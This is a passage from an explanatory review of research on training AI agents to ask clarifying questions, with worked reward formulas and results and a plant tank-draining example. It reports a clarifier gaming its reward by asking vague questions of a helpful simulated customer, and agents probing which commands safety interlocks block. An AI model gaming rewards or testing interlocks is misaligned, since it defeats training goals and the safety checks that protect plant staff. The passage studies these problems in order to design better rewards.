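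They also warn that this training can produce a model that keeps asking questions and loses the ability to answer, so they trained their model on answers too. This preserves that ability but doesn't teach the model to recognize requests that need no question.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead and put a price on the user's effort. Their reward for a reply is the average, over several simulated continuations of the conversation, of

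task score + interactivity score − min(λ × tokens, 1)

Tokens are the pieces of words that the user reads and writes, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Another language model scores interactivity. With Llama 3.1 8B, the version that did best on math problems solved 16.5 percent of them, compared with 12.5 percent for the same model prompted to ask questions and 11 percent for the unprompted model. The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions.

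Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with an AI assistant. Those using CollabLLM were 17.6 percent more satisfied and spent 10.4 percent less time than those using conventionally trained models. These results are better evidence than the rise in interactivity scores, because training directly rewarded interactivity.

### Rewarding questions that reveal the goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, score the question more directly. They trained a small separate model, called a clarifier, to watch a customer-service agent. After each action the agent takes with a software tool, the clarifier can put a question to the customer. Its reward is

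R = (1/N) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)]

The goal is a written statement of what the customer really wants, and N is its length in tokens. The clarifier itself supplies the probabilities. The reward is positive if the question and its answer make the true goal more probable, and zero if the clarifier asks nothing.

In one of their examples, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and use a particular gift card. If the clarifier asks whether she still wants the exchange, she says yes, and the average log-probability of the tokens in her goal falls from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. If it asks how she wants to pay, she gives the card number, and the average rises to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. A typical token's probability goes from 3.8 to 3.6 percent in the first case and from 3.8 to 7.3 percent in the second. "Line A, as usual?"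 would likewise get little or no reward if the operator only said yes.

The clarifier, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, was trained on 2,676 decision points from simulated retail conversations. At each point it wrote eight candidate responses, a simulated customer replied to any questions, and training made the better-scoring candidates more likely.

In early trials, the clarifier learned to exploit the simulated customer's helpfulness by repeatedly asking vague questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", which drew out the next part of the goal. Deng and colleagues replaced the customer with a stricter one that answers such questions with replies like "No, that's all."

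They tested the result on 115 retail and 50 airline jobs. The table shows the average success rate across the two domains, with Qwen3-8B as the agent.

| Clarifier | Jobs completed | Clarifier turns per job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| 1.7B model before training | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of question quality | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained with the reward above | 17.8% | 1.3 |
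| None, but the customer states everything at the start | 18.0% | 0 |

Rewarding the agent for questions that merely looked good made it worse. With the information reward, it gained nearly as much as it could have from a complete request. But the last row shows that this gain was small, since the agent failed at most jobs even when it had been told everything.

Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6 to 27.3 percent, while a larger untrained clarifier lowered it to 23.0 percent. The gain was bigger on airline jobs (5.4 points) than on retail jobs (1.4 points), although the clarifier had trained only on retail. This is encouraging for transfer between domains, but with only 50 airline jobs, a 5.4-point gain is fewer than three extra successes per agent.

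### CIGAsk: separate rewards for when and how

Li and colleagues give their model, CIGAsk, one reward for asking useful questions and another for deciding correctly whether to ask. To measure usefulness, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply deleted:

usefulness = ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without it)

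For tank 2, suppose the correct answer is "line B."

| Question and reply | P without the reply | P with the reply | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the vessel on line A closed up?" "No, they're still working on it." | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.22 − (−1.61) = 1.39 |
| "Could you tell me more?" "I want the level down." | 0.20 | 0.18 | −1.71 − (−1.61) = −0.10 |

CIGAsk multiplies usefulness by 0.3, so the first question earns 0.42 and the second loses 0.03. Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. A reply that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.08 would also earn 0.42.

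Each query is labeled as ambiguous or clear, and the reward for deciding whether to ask depends on that label. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. It also loses 0.3 if it asks about a clear query, and gets nothing if it doesn't ask. The final answer earns up to 1 more.

The main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. It has 15,087 training examples and 1,952 test examples. In a typical ambiguous case, the user asks for a tax figure without giving the year, and the financial table covers two years. GPT-4o played the user. The results table compares versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the answer score runs from 0 to 1.

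| Method | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Rewarded for the answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and usefulness | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer and decision to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three rewards (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

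The prompted model asked more often about clear queries than about ambiguous ones. The reward for the decision increased asking the most, and the usefulness reward improved the model's answers after it had asked. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter CIGAsk model scored 0.673 and asked about 54 percent of the ambiguous queries.

The full method still asks too often. Only about 16 percent of PACIFIC's queries are ambiguous, so if a model asks for clarification on 26 percent of the clear ones, roughly six in ten of its requests are unnecessary. The same training on Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, produced a model that asked for clarification on 81.3 percent of ambiguous queries and 3.1 percent of clear ones, so about one in six of its requests was unnecessary. Each result comes from a single training run, so it is hard to say how much of this difference is due to the underlying model.

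### Leaving the model unchanged

A plant that buys access to a commercial model often can't retrain it, but it can change the harness, the software around the model, which also affects how often the model asks. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tests a harness in which one agent writes code while a second looks for missing information and decides when to question the user. On software problems with details removed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 69.4 percent with two agents and 61.2 percent as a single agent.

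*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article on the paper's revised version, adds that the model solved 54.8 percent of the problems when it couldn't ask questions and 70.4 percent when it had complete descriptions. The pair of agents asked questions on 69 percent of the problems, about three each time. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair also solved 69.4 percent but asked questions on 87 percent, almost nine each time.

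Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) retested the approach in *CONTRA* on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, and found a much smaller advantage. Averaged over four models set to low reasoning effort, the approach identified 23.6 percent of the questions labeled necessary in the benchmark, compared with 19.3 percent for simply prompting the models to ask or write code.

CONTRA, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, tests each possible question before asking it:

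1. The model lists many questions, with two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that are irrelevant or that the instructions already answer.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second.
4. It runs all six on the same inputs. The question survives if at least two programs in each group agree on an output and the two groups' outputs differ.
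5. It puts up to five of the surviving questions to the user, and drops any that earlier replies have settled.

This is close to the value-of-information test. CONTRA found 38.0 percent of the necessary questions, and 45.4 percent of the questions it asked were necessary. For tank 2, an AI could simulate draining through line A with the receiving vessel closed and then open.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the model report two numbers at every step, its uncertainty about the request and its confidence that the next action will help. If uncertainty about the request reaches 0.5, the model must ask. A single confidence score can't distinguish an unclear request from a clear but difficult job, and only the unclear request calls for a question.

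Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which were missing a detail. On the household tasks, the combined score for asking when necessary and not asking otherwise was 73 percent higher than with a single confidence number. The results varied a lot by task. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48 percent of the incomplete household requests but only 10.5 percent of the incomplete shopping requests.

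The models completed slightly fewer tasks with two numbers than with one (27.0 percent against 28.6 percent, averaged over all the benchmarks), apparently because they spent effort deciding whether the request was complete. GPT-5.1's stated confidence was higher than its success rate on every benchmark. Instead of using a threshold of 0.5 for everything, a plant could set it with the rule for asking, or from past cases as conformal prediction does.

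The easiest option is a prompt. Wang and colleagues' Ask-when-Needed prompt tells an agent to question the user whenever an unclear instruction gets in its way, and it outperformed earlier methods on their benchmark of flawed tool requests. But an AI that hasn't thought about the vessel will see no obstacle in line A, so it will open the valve without asking and the level will fall.

### Would these methods work in a plant?

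The rewards need a known correct answer, which a simulator can supply if engineers write one for every scenario. Deciding what should count as correct is harder. Deng and colleagues derive their reward by assuming that the user's intent is fixed before the clarifier asks anything. That assumption fails for an operator who has forgotten about the vessel. If the training data record this operator's goal as "drain through line A," a question that leads the operator to switch to line B makes the recorded goal less probable, so the question could earn a negative reward despite its value. Developers could avoid this by rewarding any action that informed operators would accept.

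Simulated operators also have to answer sensibly. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, CIGAsk's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and CIGAsk asked about only 46 percent of the ambiguous queries. The small model's reply matched the user's real intention in only one of eight cases checked. Real operators are sometimes wrong too, so a developer might want to include occasional bad answers in training, but too many will train the model not to ask.

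No one has tested whether this training carries over to operating equipment. In PACIFIC, the model can see both years in the table and only has to ask which one the user means. Coding agents already ask that kind of question more readily than "Is this safe?" Training on more questions like it might not help an AI notice an open job in a maintenance log. None of the trained models described here had more than 9 billion parameters, so how much today's leading models would benefit is also unknown.

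Timing is a more immediate problem because Deng and colleagues' clarifier can ask a question only after the agent has used a tool. In one of their airline cases, a customer had a $600 limit that could have applied to the upgrade alone or to the whole trip. The clarifier asked which the customer meant only after the agent had bought the upgrade. On tank 2, the equivalent question would come after the drain had opened. A plant would have to run the clarifier before any action that the AI can't undo.

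None of these methods gives extra weight to irreversible harm. CIGAsk caps usefulness at 2 before multiplying by 0.3, so a reply revealing that someone is inside the vessel can score at most 0.6, the same maximum as a reply giving the year of a tax figure. CONTRA keeps a question about any stable difference in output, whether that difference is a misplaced comma or a deleted file. Matsnev's two numbers could both look reassuring for "Drain tank 2 through line A," because the request is complete and the action will lower the level. Ji and colleagues found that agents hardly respond to how far harm would spread, and these rewards would not train them to respond to it more.

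### A reward that includes harm

The following reward is an illustration that nobody has tested. It reuses the invented values from the rule for asking, in which a routine drain gains 1, a question costs 2, and draining into an open vessel loses 500:

reward = value of the result − cost of questions − cost of delay − expected harm

Expected harm is 500 times the chance that the vessel is open, given what the AI has checked. The table covers the earlier case in which the log shows an open job, the vessel has a 5 percent chance of actually being open, and the operator is at the desk.

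| What the AI does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Opens line A without checking | 0.95 − 25 = −24.05 |
| Asks "Line A, as usual?", gets a yes out of habit and opens line A | −24.05 − 2 = −26.05 |
| Asks whether the vessel is closed and acts on a reliable answer | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Uses line B and says so | −2.8 |
| Stops without telling anyone | −10, if an unfinished job costs that much |

When a mix-up would lose only 1, acting earns 0.90 and asking still earns −1, so the same reward trains the model not to ask. This reward covers most of what the five measures in the previous section would test, though it penalizes a needless question as much as a useful one.

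As in the simulator test, training should subtract the expected harm every time the AI opens line A without checking, so that the AI gets no credit for luck. Suppose the simulator instead subtracted 500 only after an actual accident, and the model tried each situation eight times, as Deng and colleagues' clarifier did. Even if the model opened line A all eight times, about two-thirds of such groups would contain no accident (0.95⁸ = 0.66). In those groups, guessing would score 1 each time and look better than asking.

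The training algorithm can also cancel out differences in the size of penalties for harm. Both 2026 methods rescale rewards within each group of attempts by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If seven attempts score 1 and the eighth scores −500, the eighth ends up about 2.6 standard deviations below the average, exactly where it would be if it had scored −5. A developer who wanted the model to learn that one mistake is a hundred times worse than another would have to divide by a fixed number instead.

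The simulator should include the plant's interlocks and apply the full penalty of 24 to any attempt to open line A without checking, even when an interlock blocks it. Otherwise the model could learn to try commands and see which ones the software blocks, as Joo and Kim's agents did.
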